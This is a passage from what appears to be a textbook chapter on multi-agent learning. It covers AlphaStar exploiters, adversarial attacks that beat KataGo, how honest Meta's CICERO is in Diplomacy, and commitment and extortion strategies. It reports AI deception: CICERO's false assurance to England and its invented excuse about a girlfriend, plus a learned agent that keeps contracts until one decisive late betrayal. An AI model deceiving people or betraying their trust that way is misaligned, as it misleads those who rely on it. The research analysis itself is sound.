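Huang and colleagues saw the same decline when they rebuilt AlphaStar's league. They favour the second explanation, that an exploiter starting again from the imitation network has to catch up with a main agent that has never stopped improving. Han and colleagues, who had less computing power, saw a similar problem when they shortened the exploiters' training periods to save time: the exploiters could hardly keep up with the main agent. Their copy of AlphaStar's league also lost variety within five days, and its agents came to rely on the same few ground units.

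Both teams tried to give the exploiters a better start. Han and colleagues trained six imitation networks, each on human games with a particular unit or strategy, and started some exploiters from these. Other exploiters continued from earlier ones instead of starting again. After up to 33 days of training, their main agent won 13 of 14 games against three human players ranked from Diamond to Master, the two divisions below Grandmaster.

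Huang and colleagues used *goal-conditioned exploiters*, which receive a human strategy to follow until their next reset. In 30% of resets, the exploiter starts as a copy of the current main agent and refines one of the strategies that agent wins with most often. In 50%, it starts from the imitation network and learns a strategy that the main agent carries out poorly. The remaining exploiters work as they did in AlphaStar.

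The researchers trained their new system, ROA-Star, and their copy of AlphaStar for ten days each with the same computing resources. They then tested both main agents against every player from both leagues.

| | AlphaStar copy | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | 70.2% | 84.1% |
| Win rate against its worst opponent | 1% | 44% |

The AlphaStar copy won 70.2% of its games on average, but at least one opponent beat it almost every time. This supports the view that its exploiters had missed serious weaknesses. However, the copy's main agent had trained for only about a twentieth as many steps as DeepMind's, so the original may have been more robust.

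Besides better exploiters, ROA-Star had a network that estimated the opponent's hidden forces, and it received a reward for useful scouting. In a separate five-day test, adding these features to the AlphaStar copy raised its win rate against a strategy based on Stalkers from 22% to 52%. Some of the original system's weakness therefore came from not detecting what the opponent was doing.

Exploiters can be trained with less computation if they are rewarded for more than the final result. In *Minimax Exploiter*, Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024) gave an exploiter extra reward for reaching positions that the main agent's own network rated as bad for the main agent. The exploiter learned faster than standard ones in several games, including Connect 4. This method makes it easier to find weaknesses, but it can't show when none are left.

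Huang and colleagues also tested ROA-Star, after 50 days of training, in repeated games against the same players, which the Battle.net games had not included. Three professionals each played it 20 times, in two sessions a week apart, and could study replays between games. ROA-Star beat one of them 12–8 and tied the other two 10–10.

The researchers conclude that the professionals found no strategy that could continually beat ROA-Star. But they also report that it led all three at first and that its win rate fell as the professionals learned more about it. In the two series that ended 10–10, it must therefore have lost more than half of the later games. Twenty games are too few to show whether the decline would have continued.

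### Beating superhuman Go programs

Training AlphaStar's main exploiters came close to the test described earlier, in which researchers train a new opponent against a frozen agent, but the exploiters' target kept changing and their training time was limited. Researchers have run the full test on KataGo, a Go program that learned through self-play and plays far better than any human. KataGo didn't train in a league, so the first results concern self-play, though some of the later defences are more like a league.

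Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained attackers on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attackers planned ahead by using KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. The first attacker won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that didn't search ahead. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. Training this attacker took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

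The researchers then added a rule to KataGo that prevented these early passes, and trained another attacker. This one lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then captured the ring before KataGo protected it. This *cyclic attack* won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and still won 72% when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

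The attackers beat KataGo, which beats professionals, but they were not good at Go in general and even amateurs could beat them. Self-play between strong agents would be unlikely to produce a player as weak as the attacker in this loop. This is a reason for caution about the AlphaStar result, because finding few loops among the main agents doesn't rule out weaknesses that a much weaker specialist could exploit.

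Human experts also learned the cyclic attack and used it without computer help to beat several superhuman Go programs, so more than one network had the weakness.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developer had already adopted, starts a small fraction of self-play games from positions that occur in cyclic attacks. The resulting networks defended well against the original attacker, but new attackers could still beat them.

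The second defence resembles a small league with one main agent and one exploiter. In each of nine rounds, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its games in each round against the attacker and the rest against itself. The final version lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to the attackers it had trained against. The table shows how new attackers did against the first two defences.

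| Defended version | Attack | KataGo's search per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra positions, December 2023 | Tricks KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Extra positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Long ring, from a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |

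The separately trained attacker in the last row used less than 5% of the compute that went into training the program it beat. More search helped KataGo resist the attacks, but its newest network, from May 2024, still lost more than half its games in the strongest test.

People can see that the cyclic attacks all work in much the same way, and can defend against them about equally easily. KataGo learned to stop the versions it had faced but didn't reliably generalise to new ones. The TStarBot-X agent's reaction to walls was a milder form of the same problem, because it had also learned a response to one particular opponent. Adding exploiters therefore helps only to the extent that the agent generalises from their attacks or the exploiters cover the attacks it will face later.

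The third defence was to replace KataGo's type of neural network with a *vision transformer*, which processes the board differently. The new program reached a professional level but also lost to cyclic attacks. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because an agent that meets only opponents like itself gains little from exploring unusual positions. This explanation is plausible, but they reached it mainly by ruling out the network type. The program that went through nine rounds of training doesn't settle the question, because it began as a self-play network and still played 82% of its games against itself.

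## CICERO and honesty among Diplomacy agents

In Diplomacy, unlike in StarCraft II or Go, a player can gain from an opponent's trust. Seven players each control a country on a map of Europe and compete for 34 supply centres, and a player who holds 18 wins outright. Each turn, players talk privately in pairs, then all submit their orders at the same time. When two sides are equally strong, usually neither can advance, but units can support those of another player, so players need allies to make progress. The rules don't enforce promises, though, and allies are still competing with each other to win.

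CICERO, Meta's 2022 program, plays Diplomacy in ordinary English and usually beats people. Researchers disagree about how honest it is, and the answer depends partly on how it connects its messages to its moves.

### Why self-play was not enough

Meta's researchers first tried self-play without human data. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) report in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models* that their 2021 program was superhuman at two-player versions of Diplomacy without messages but did poorly in games with several people.

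With seven players, an equilibrium policy is no longer safe against every opponent, and it may work badly with policies from another equilibrium. For example, everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the right, but a driver who keeps left where everyone else keeps right is likely to crash. The self-play program had learned a policy that didn't match the customs of its potential human allies.

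Imitating people has a different weakness. In one position, an imitation model gave a 94% probability to England sending an army to Norway. The researchers then added a message in which Russia thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium. England had not agreed to this, but the model now gave Belgium an 85% probability. People usually send such thanks after a real agreement, so the model treated the message as evidence of one. A false message could therefore steer this model, just as insistence could win concessions from the imitation model in Deal or No Deal.

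### Penalising distance from human play

A planning method called piKL combines the two approaches. It starts with an *anchor policy*, τ, which is a network's prediction of what a person would do. It then assumes that each player i chooses a policy π to maximise

U = u(π, others' policies) − λ × D(π ‖ τ).

Here u is the player's expected score. D is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average of log(π/τ) over the actions the player takes. It grows as the policy moves away from human play, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

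At each step, the algorithm updates every player's policy, giving each action a probability proportional to τ × exp(Q/λ), where Q is the average score the action would have earned against the other players' policies so far. It then averages each player's policies over all steps, much as CFR does in poker.

Suppose people in some position support their ally 80% of the time and attack 20% of the time, and that attacking would raise a player's expected score by 5 percentage points. The formula gives these predictions:

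| λ | Probability of attack |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 23% |
| 0.1 | 29% |
| 0.03 | 57% |
| 0.01 | 97% |

A large λ keeps the prediction close to human habit, and a small one lets the score decide.

DeepNash's penalty has the same form, but DeepNash keeps replacing its reference policy, so the original reference loses its influence. Meta's method keeps the human anchor throughout self-play. This limits drift from human play, much as imitation updates kept the Deal or No Deal negotiators' English intact.

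Diplodocus, Meta's program for Diplomacy without messages, uses a version of piKL that draws λ from a range of values, so it plans for some opponents who stay close to usual human play and others who mostly pursue points. Bakhtin and colleagues describe its play as expert-level. CICERO does the same with six values of λ from 0.001 to 0.3, and also talks with other players.

### From prediction to message

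The researchers had records of 125,261 human games, of which 40,408 included messages. They trained a language model to imitate the 12.9 million messages in those games. Separately, they used self-play RL, anchored to human play, to train the networks that estimate scores and suggest moves. The self-play games contained no messages, because simulating the conversations would have required too much computation. RL therefore rewarded CICERO's networks for good moves but not for messages.

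During a turn, CICERO repeats these steps:

1. **Predict moves.** An imitation network reads the board and the conversations and estimates what each player would do.
2. **Plan.** CICERO runs piKL with each of the other players separately, because each conversation is private. It combines the resulting predictions and chooses the orders with the highest expected score for itself, with a small bonus for orders that fit the conversation.
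3. **Form an intent.** The *intent* contains CICERO's planned orders and a set of orders for the player it is writing to. CICERO picks the latter from moves the recipient might plausibly make, choosing the one that helps CICERO most.
4. **Write a message.** The language model drafts a message to match the intent.
5. **Filter.** Several checks reject drafts that are nonsensical, contradict the intent or give too much away.
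6. **Plan again.** CICERO recalculates its plan whenever it sends or receives a message. At the end of the turn, it plays its latest plan.

The fourth step required training messages labelled with intents, but the human records had no such labels. Labelling each message with the orders its sender later gave would have taught the model to lie. From examples where a person promised support and then attacked, the model would have learned to write friendly messages when it planned an attack.

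CICERO's developers instead trained a separate network to predict orders from conversations, after removing the 5% of turns that looked most dishonest. A turn looked dishonest if the next one was likely to open with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn". This network then labelled every message with the orders that would follow if the sender were honest. Only the labelling network was trained on the "truthful" data, while the language model learned from the whole collection, including the lies, with labels that matched what the liars had said rather than what they did.

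The labels worked fairly well. Diplomacy experts judged 93% of CICERO's unfiltered messages consistent with its plan, compared with 83% for a version without intents.

One filter then rejects messages that make CICERO's planned orders seem less likely to a reader. On a test set, it caught 65% of the messages that contradicted the plan. Another filter runs when the choice of message could matter a lot. It predicts how the recipient would respond to each of eight drafts and drops the three that would leave CICERO's plan with the lowest expected score. This discourages CICERO from telling a victim about a planned attack, and can produce the silence before a betrayal described earlier. This filter is the part of CICERO that comes closest to selecting for deception, because it judges a message by what the recipient will do after reading it.

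### Results against people

CICERO played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, with five minutes for negotiation each turn. Each game's points were divided among the seven players in proportion to the squares of their supply-centre counts, and an equal share would be 14.3%. CICERO averaged 25.8% and its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five.

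CICERO had not trained with these people, so the result is good evidence that a human anchor helps an agent cope with unfamiliar partners. But nobody told the players during a game that one of their opponents was a program. In an earlier experiment without messages, some people had tried to identify the program so they could attack it.

Conversation helped CICERO coordinate, though less than it helped people. Bakhtin and colleagues counted how often CICERO supported another player's move, or another player supported CICERO's, and the supported unit actually made the move. CICERO's orders produced 2.6 of these per game, compared with 2.1 for the orders it planned before talking and 3.5 for human players.

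Simulated games gave a misleading picture of why talking helps. Against six imitation agents, CICERO averaged 32.0% with messages and 13.7% without. A version that sent about four times as many messages averaged 50.4%, and removing the intents did no harm. The imitation agents had learned that people who exchange many friendly messages tend to treat each other well, so CICERO could win them over by writing more. Against six copies of CICERO, the extra messages raised the average only from 14.3% to 15.7%, which is close to the margin of error. If the developers had used RL to improve CICERO's messages against imitation agents, it might have learned to flood people with friendly chat.

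### How an honest message can precede a betrayal

Suppose CICERO is playing France and tells England that it will stay out of the English Channel. Its planned orders keep it out, so the message is honest. Germany then proposes a joint attack on England. CICERO plans again, finds that the attack now has a higher expected score, and orders its fleet into the Channel. The message to England was true when CICERO sent it, but it no longer matches CICERO's plan. The procedure does not require CICERO to send a correction, and if it drafts one, the filter may reject it.

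We can estimate how strongly a promise holds CICERO back. When choosing its own orders, it maximises expected score + 0.003 × log τ, where τ is the probability that the imitation network assigns to those orders after reading the conversation. Suppose that after CICERO promises not to attack, the network assigns 95% to staying out and 5% to attacking. The log term then favours staying out by 0.003 × log(0.95/0.05), or about 0.009, so CICERO will attack if that raises its expected score by more than 0.9 percentage points. Even if the network assigns 99% to staying out, a gain of 1.4 points is enough.

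CICERO's promises about later turns are even weaker, because it plans only its orders for the current turn. It fills in the later orders in its intent using a model of what people would do, so an offer to support someone next year reflects what a person might do in its place rather than a plan CICERO has worked out.

CICERO also has little ability to predict how losing another player's trust will hurt it later. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't model how its messages might affect a relationship over the rest of the game. The network that estimates future scores receives the board and recent orders but no messages. It therefore can't distinguish between attacking a player who had received a promise and attacking one who hadn't, though a person would expect the first player to be angrier.

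### Was CICERO "largely honest"?

Bakhtin and colleagues write that they controlled CICERO's dialogue so that it would be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, dispute this and call CICERO "an expert liar". They quote Mike Lewis, one of its developers, as saying that CICERO would "never intentionally backstab". They define deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. This definition covers patterns of behaviour and doesn't require an AI system to have beliefs or intentions.

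Their most serious example comes from a league game in which CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would help defend England if anyone moved there. Once England believed this, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception, and argue that CICERO can't simply have changed its mind, because it made the plan with Germany before reassuring England.

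The order of the messages rules out the innocent explanation in the Channel example. But it doesn't show that CICERO planned the lie, since the planner chooses orders and has no step for inventing false statements. The language model had learned from people who made such offers before attacking. An offer to help "if anyone invades" is also conditional, so a filter that compares messages with the current orders may miss it. The other filter, which favours messages that get a useful response, could then have let the reassurance through. To find out what happened, researchers would need the intent behind each message and the drafts that CICERO rejected, as well as the transcript.

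What produced the message matters for explaining CICERO's behaviour, but it made little difference to England. CICERO sent a false assurance, England believed it, and CICERO benefited, which meets the definition of deception used earlier regardless of the cause.

Other examples could be explained by CICERO changing its plans. It agreed with England to keep an area free of military units, but soon proposed to Germany that the two of them attack England. In another game, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia. When the Russian player asked why, CICERO replied that it had expected Russia to attack first.

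A fourth example probably came from imitation alone. After a technical fault took CICERO offline for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and it said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues suggest that this may have increased the player's trust by making CICERO seem human. That is possible, but the planner had no representation of girlfriends or telephone calls. The developers knew the language model made up details about its personal life, and had blocked about 100 words and phrases to reduce this.

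Park and colleagues show that CICERO sometimes misled people, which is consistent with its being "largely honest". They searched the transcripts for examples but don't report how often it did so, so their evidence can't show whether CICERO was less honest than the people it played.

### Counting lies and broken promises

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues made that comparison in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024). They ran 24 games, with more than 200 hours of human play. Each game had two to four people, and CICERO filled the remaining places. They told the people in advance that a program was playing. CICERO won 20 of the games.

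To measure deception and persuasion, researchers recorded the orders each player planned before negotiating, the messages they sent, and the orders they finally submitted. They asked human players to enter a plan before talking, and they logged CICERO's intent. A language parser then converted the messages into specific moves.

The researchers counted a *broken commitment* when a player said they would make a move and then didn't. They counted *persuasion* when a player made a suggested move that wasn't in their original plan. The table gives broken commitments as a share of all messages, and successful persuasion as a share of attempts.

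| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Rate | Successful persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CICERO to a person | 6,960 | 53 | 0.8% | 10.9% |
| Person to CICERO | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Person to person | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| CICERO to CICERO | 13,319 | 77 | 0.6% | 7.0% |

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people were more deceptive and more persuasive than CICERO. The evidence on persuasion is fairly strong. People changed their plans about twice as often when another person made a suggestion as when CICERO did, and the detector was correct in 81% of the cases it flagged. However, the players knew about CICERO and became good at identifying it, which may have made them less willing to follow its advice.

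The evidence on deception is weaker. Only 51% of the broken commitments that the detector flagged were real. The researchers also divided by all messages rather than by the number of promises, which lowers CICERO's rate because it wrote more than people did. The first two rows of the table cover the same pairs of players, so we can compare the counts directly. CICERO broke 53 commitments to people, and people broke 63 to CICERO. With a detector this unreliable, that difference is too small to show which side was more honest.

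People also labelled their own lies, marking 273 messages to CICERO and 45 to other people. Wongkamjan and colleagues report these as 3.7% and 0.6% of all the messages people sent. They make up about 5.3% of the messages people sent to CICERO and about 2.0% of those they sent to each other. By either measure, people lied to CICERO more often, perhaps because they didn't expect a program to hold a grudge. CICERO couldn't label its own messages, so there is no matching figure for it.

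The recipients, however, suspected a lie in 14.4% of CICERO's messages and 7.1% of other people's. But they correctly identified only five of the 45 lies that people told each other. Their suspicion of CICERO might reflect real deception, careless contradictions or distrust of a program.

Broken commitments are also a narrow measure. The measure misses false promises of a general alliance and counts innocent changes of plan. In the North Sea case, it would probably miss the offer to defend England, because CICERO didn't name a move it would definitely make. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) instead uses CICERO's own estimates of future scores to flag proposals that are likely to be deceptive.

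On these measures, CICERO broke explicit promises about as often as the people it played, and it was worse at persuading them. Its main advantage was its choice of moves. In a further 180 games between copies of CICERO, Wongkamjan and colleagues let three copies in each game send messages. Playing as France instead of Russia gained a copy 2.8 supply centres, while the most useful kind of message gained it only about 0.2 more than random messages did, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

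### Contracts, betrayal and punishment

CICERO's planner gave almost no weight to the consequences of breaking a promise. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) studied what happens when other agents punish broken promises. They took agents that had learned Diplomacy without messages, first from human games and then by RL, stopped training their networks, and added rules for making contracts.

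A contract restricts what two players may do on the next turn. In a peace contract, the players agree not to attack each other. In the other kind, they agree on the exact orders each will give. The agents simulate the next turn under possible contracts and look for deals that benefit both sides. When the researchers made contracts binding, agents that could agree on exact orders won up to 2.5 times as often as agents that couldn't communicate. Peace contracts gave a smaller advantage, of up to 56%.

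The researchers then allowed agents to break contracts. A *conditional deviator* signs a contract, assumes that its partner will comply, and chooses the orders that are best for itself. It won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their contracts, because it already knew its partner's moves when it planned its own.

One defence was to refuse all further contracts with an agent that had broken one. A stronger defence was to punish it. A *sanctioning agent* normally keeps its contracts and maximises its own chance of winning. After another agent breaks a contract with it, it maximises

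own chance of winning − α × the deviator's chance of winning.

The researchers set α to 1, so a sanctioning agent values lowering the deviator's chance of winning as much as raising its own by the same amount. Suppose one move would raise the agent's chance by 4 percentage points and leave the deviator's unchanged, while a second would raise the agent's chance by only 1 point but lower the deviator's by 10. The first move scores 4 and the second scores 11, so the agent chooses the second and gives up 3 points of its own chance to punish the deviator. When sanctioning agents were in the majority, they won more often than conditional deviators did.

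The researchers next adjusted a deviator to play against six sanctioning agents. This *learned deviator* keeps every contract until the immediate gain from betrayal is large enough and the other players are too weak to retaliate effectively. They tested different thresholds for both conditions and kept the best pair. With peace contracts, the learned deviator honoured 99.8% of its agreements. It broke the rest on turn 82 on average, in games that averaged 101 turns. People sometimes play Diplomacy the same way, keeping their promises until one decisive betrayal near the end.

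An agent can therefore have an almost perfect record of honesty and still betray its partners when it matters most. This is another reason not to rely on the rate of broken promises in CICERO's games. The learned deviator won 53% of the games in which it broke a contract, but the betrayals probably didn't cause most of those wins, because it waited until its rivals were weak before betraying them. Across all games, it won only 1.7% more often than the sanctioning agents.

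Punishment made honesty almost as advantageous as betrayal, without any reward for honesty itself. But the deviator "learned" in a much narrower sense than agents trained by RL do. The researchers adjusted two thresholds and left its networks unchanged, so a more flexible agent might find a better way to cheat. The sanctioning agents couldn't learn and were committed to punishing however much it hurt their own results, so the deviator had to adapt to them.

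Kramár and colleagues found this arrangement was only close to an equilibrium. Punishing hurts the punisher's own results when many agents break contracts, so a sanctioning agent that could learn might stop punishing, or start breaking contracts itself. They suggest that playing repeated games against the same opponents could strengthen the incentive to cooperate.

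## Why a fixed strategy can beat an opponent that learns

An agent that can't change, like the sanctioning agents in Diplomacy, can gain an advantage because its opponents have to adapt to it. In games much simpler than Diplomacy, researchers have worked out how large this advantage can be and when it disappears.

### Committed drivers in a population of learners

In Chicken, a driver who always goes straight gets +1 against a learner, which learns to give way and gets −1. But two committed drivers crash and get −10 each, so commitment is an advantage only while it is rare.

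Suppose a share c of a large population always goes straight, the rest are learners, and drivers meet at random. When two learners meet, they settle on the random equilibrium and average −0.1 each. The average scores are then:

- Committed driver: (1 − c) × 1 + c × (−10) = 1 − 11c
- Learner: (1 − c) × (−0.1) + c × (−1) = −0.1 − 0.9c

Committed drivers do better while c is below 1.1/10.1, or about 11%. At that threshold, both types average about −0.2. If drivers tend to switch to whichever type scores more, the population will settle there, and everyone will do worse than if all were learners.

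The 11% limit depends on the penalty for a crash. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) uses the same payoffs except that a crash scores −100, which lowers the limit to about 1%. The limit also depends a little on how learners play against each other. If one learner in each pair goes straight and the other swerves, learners average 0 together and the limit is 10%. The calculation ignores crashes that happen while a learner is still learning, so it applies only to long series of games.

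The most important assumption is that a learner adjusts to each partner separately, because commitment gives an advantage only if learners respond to the committed player in particular. Suppose instead that a learner uses a single policy for the whole population, and that fewer than one driver in ten is committed. The learners will then swerve more often with everybody, until drivers as a whole go straight one time in ten. At that rate, swerving and going straight both have an average payoff of −0.1, so the committed drivers earn no more than anyone else.

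### The Stackelberg value and the "Bully" strategy

The *Stackelberg value* of a game is the most a player can get by committing first to a strategy, when the other player sees the commitment and chooses a best response. The commitment can be to a random mix of moves. As Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) point out in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, this value is never lower than what the player would get in a Nash equilibrium, and is often higher.

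The Stackelberg value in Chicken is +1. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma it is only 1, the payoff for mutual defection. In two-player zero-sum games it equals the equilibrium result, so a poker program like Libratus gains nothing from this kind of commitment, which helps only when the players' interests partly agree.

*Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games* (Littman and Stone, 2001) tested a simple strategy of this kind, called Bully. Bully works out the opponent's best response to each move it could make, then always plays the move that gives Bully the highest score against that response. A second strategy, Godfather, offers a deal that is good for both sides and punishes the opponent whenever it doesn't keep to the deal. In the prisoner's dilemma, Godfather is the *tit-for-tat* strategy, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

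The opponents used Q-learning, a standard RL method that estimates how much each move will earn and usually plays the one with the highest estimate. One version had no memory of earlier rounds, and the other remembered its own last move. Each pair played 30,000 rounds, and the table gives average scores over the last 5,000.

| Game | Learner vs. learner | Bully vs. learner | Godfather vs. learner without memory | Godfather vs. learner with memory |
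|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 2.39–2.87 | 3.37 | 2.85 | 2.95 |
| Assurance | 1.43–1.93 | 2.85 | 1.39 | 2.81 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.16–1.20 | 1.20 | 1.38 | 2.95 |

In this version of Chicken, a player who goes straight gets 3.5 if the other yields, the one who yields gets 1.5, and both get 1 if they crash. Bully earned almost the full 3.5, falling short only because the learners occasionally moved at random. If learners average 2.5 against each other, committing would earn more than learning until about two-thirds of the population were committed, because crashing is only 0.5 worse than yielding.

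*Assurance* resembles the stag hunt. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but a player who cooperates alone gets 0. Two learners often got stuck on mutual defection. Bully was stubborn without being aggressive, because it always cooperated. The learner found that it did best to cooperate too, and both sides gained.

Bully gained nothing in the prisoner's dilemma, as expected from its Stackelberg value of 1. Godfather did much better, but only against the learner that remembered its own last move. The other learner could not connect the punishment with its own defection.

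### Guarantees against any no-regret learner

Bully succeeded against Q-learning, and Deng and colleagues proved a more general result about *no-regret* learners, which over a long game do almost as well as they would have done by repeating any single action. The CFR algorithm behind Libratus has this property. Against any such learner, a player who knows the game can get an average score as close as it likes to the Stackelberg value, provided that the learner has no redundant actions, meaning actions it could give up without doing worse, whatever the opponent does.

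In the proof, the player uses a fixed strategy: its Stackelberg strategy, adjusted very slightly so that the response it wants is strictly the learner's best one. Each time the learner responds differently, it loses at least a small fixed amount compared with that best response. If the learner did this in more than a vanishing share of rounds, its losses would add up and it would no longer be a no-regret learner.

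The player can sometimes do even better by changing course once, at a time chosen in advance. Deng and colleagues give an example like the one below. The first number in each cell is the committed player's score, and the second is the learner's.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The player wants the 2 points it gets when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right. But if it plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle, and the Stackelberg value is 0.

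Now suppose the learner always picks the action with the best total so far, and the player plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. After the first half, the learner's totals are +5 for Left, 0 for Right and −500 for Middle. Left's total falls below zero within a few rounds of the switch. Middle gains a point each round but starts 500 points behind Right, so Right has the best total almost to the end. The player collects 2 points in nearly every round of the second half and averages close to 1 point per round overall.

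The player can beat the Stackelberg value because the learner has a long memory. Deng and colleagues show that the player can't do this if the learner also checks each of its actions separately. Such a learner would find that Middle would have scored more in the rounds when it played Right. The player also can't beat the value if the learner has only two actions, as in Chicken.

Both the guarantee and the trick require the player to know the learner's payoffs. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners? (2023)* describes a game in which a player without this knowledge can find the Stackelberg strategy against some common learners only after a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of actions. The guarantee also weakens with more players. *Playing against no-regret players (2022)* gives an example with two learners in which the committed player gets less than the Stackelberg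 value.

### Owners who misinform their own agents

An owner can commit an agent to a course of action without giving it a fixed policy. Suppose two people each send a learning agent to play Chicken, and one of them tells her agent that a crash carries no penalty. With these false payoffs, going straight is better whatever the other agent does. Her agent therefore learns to always go straight, and the other agent, which has the true payoffs, learns to swerve.

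In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) analyse owners in this position. In one of their examples, two firms let no-regret agents decide how much to produce. The market price is 1 minus the total quantity, and each unit really costs ½ to make. The table shows what happens when the owners report lower costs to their agents.

| Reported costs | Quantities | Price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
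|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ and ½ (both true) | 1/6 and 1/6 | 0.667 | 1/36 | 1/36 |
| 3/8 and ½ | 1/4 and 1/8 | 0.625 | 1/32 | 1/64 |
| 2/5 and 2/5 | 1/5 and 1/5 | 0.600 | 1/50 | 1/50 |

In the second row, firm 1's agent produces more than its true costs justify. This would lower its profit if nothing else changed, but firm 2's agent responds by producing less, so firm 1's profit rises. A quarter is also the quantity firm 1 would choose if it could publicly commit first.

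Firm 2's owner has the same incentive. The third row shows the equilibrium between the two owners, where both firms earn less than if both had been honest, although their customers pay less. Kolumbus and Nisan also describe a game in which both owners misreport and both gain, and variants of matching pennies in which misreporting leaves both with the same profit as honesty.

These are theorems about long-run averages rather than observations of real owners. But they suggest that an agent's stubbornness may also come from its training reward. A designer whose reward penalizes failure too lightly may unintentionally create the same kind of commitment.

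### Deriving an extortion strategy

A player gains little by committing to a single move in the prisoner's dilemma, but in a repeated game it can commit to a rule for responding to the previous round. Godfather's rule treated both sides equally, but *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) showed that a player can also enforce an unequal division of the payoffs.

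The rule consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the last round. Press and Dyson found suitable values by making a determinant equal zero, so researchers call these *zero-determinant strategies*. A shorter argument gives the same result for an extortion factor of 3:

1. Over a long game, the extorter must switch from cooperation to defection as often as it switches back, give or take one. Its average change in cooperation from one round to the next is therefore zero.
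2. If it cooperates with probability p after a round in which it cooperated, its expected change is p − 1. If it defected in the last round, the expected change is p. The average of these changes, weighted by how often each outcome occurs, is zero whatever the opponent does.
3. The extorter chooses its probabilities so that each change is proportional to (own payoff − 1) − 3 × (opponent's payoff − 1), where 1 is the payoff for mutual defection. The average of this expression must then also be zero.
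4. The extorter's average gain over mutual defection is therefore exactly three times the opponent's.

The table shows this calculation for the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Dividing by 13 or more keeps every probability between 0 and 1, and Press and Dyson's example corresponds to dividing by 26.

| Last round (extorter, opponent) | Payoffs | Expression in step 3 | Expected change | Probability of cooperating |
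|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3, 3 | −4 | −4/26 | 11/13 |
| Cooperated, defected | 0, 5 | −13 | −13/26 | 1/2 |
| Defected, cooperated | 5, 0 | 7 | 7/26 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the opponent always cooperates, the extorter cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 and defects in the other 4. It averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11 = 3.73, and the opponent averages (7 × 3)/11 = 1.91. Compared with mutual defection, the extorter gains 2.73 and the opponent gains 0.91. A longer memory doesn't help the opponent, since Press and Dyson prove that some short-memory strategy would give the same scores.

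### Why a naive learner gives in

Suppose the opponent cooperates at a fixed rate, whatever happened in the last round. We can calculate how both scores change as it raises that rate.

| Opponent cooperates | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent's score | 1.00 | 1.28 | 1.52 | 1.73 | 1.91 |
| Extorter's score | 1.00 | 1.83 | 2.56 | 3.20 | 3.73 |

A naive learner's score against the extorter rises whenever it cooperates more, so it keeps increasing its cooperation until it always cooperates. The extorter gains three times as much at each step, but the learner follows only its own score. The learner still scores more than it would against another naive learner, because the two would end up defecting and get 1 each.

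Press and Dyson simulated opponents with more complicated rules, using an extortion factor of 5. In every run, the opponent improved its own score in small steps and ended up giving the extorter the highest score possible. They didn't prove that this always happens. Lu and colleagues later trained a neural agent that found extortion by itself when it played naive learners.

The extorter also has to leave the opponent some reason to cooperate. As the extortion factor rises, the extorter's best possible score approaches 4.33, while the opponent's falls towards 1, the payoff for mutual defection. The opponent then gains so little by cooperating that it might take a very long time to respond, or fail to detect the gain among the random variations in its score.

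An opponent that understands the situation can instead refuse to cooperate, in the hope that the extorter will offer better terms. This lowers the opponent's score by up to 0.91 per round and the extorter's by up to 2.73. Refusing makes sense only if the extorter can change its strategy. Press and Dyson point out that resistance is useless against a player who has fixed the strategy and left.

People often resist extortion. *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) paired people with either extortionate or generous strategies. The extortionate strategies outscored each of their human opponents but earned less than the generous ones, because people refused to cooperate fully with them. The toughest Deal or No Deal agent had a similar problem when people preferred no deal to giving in.

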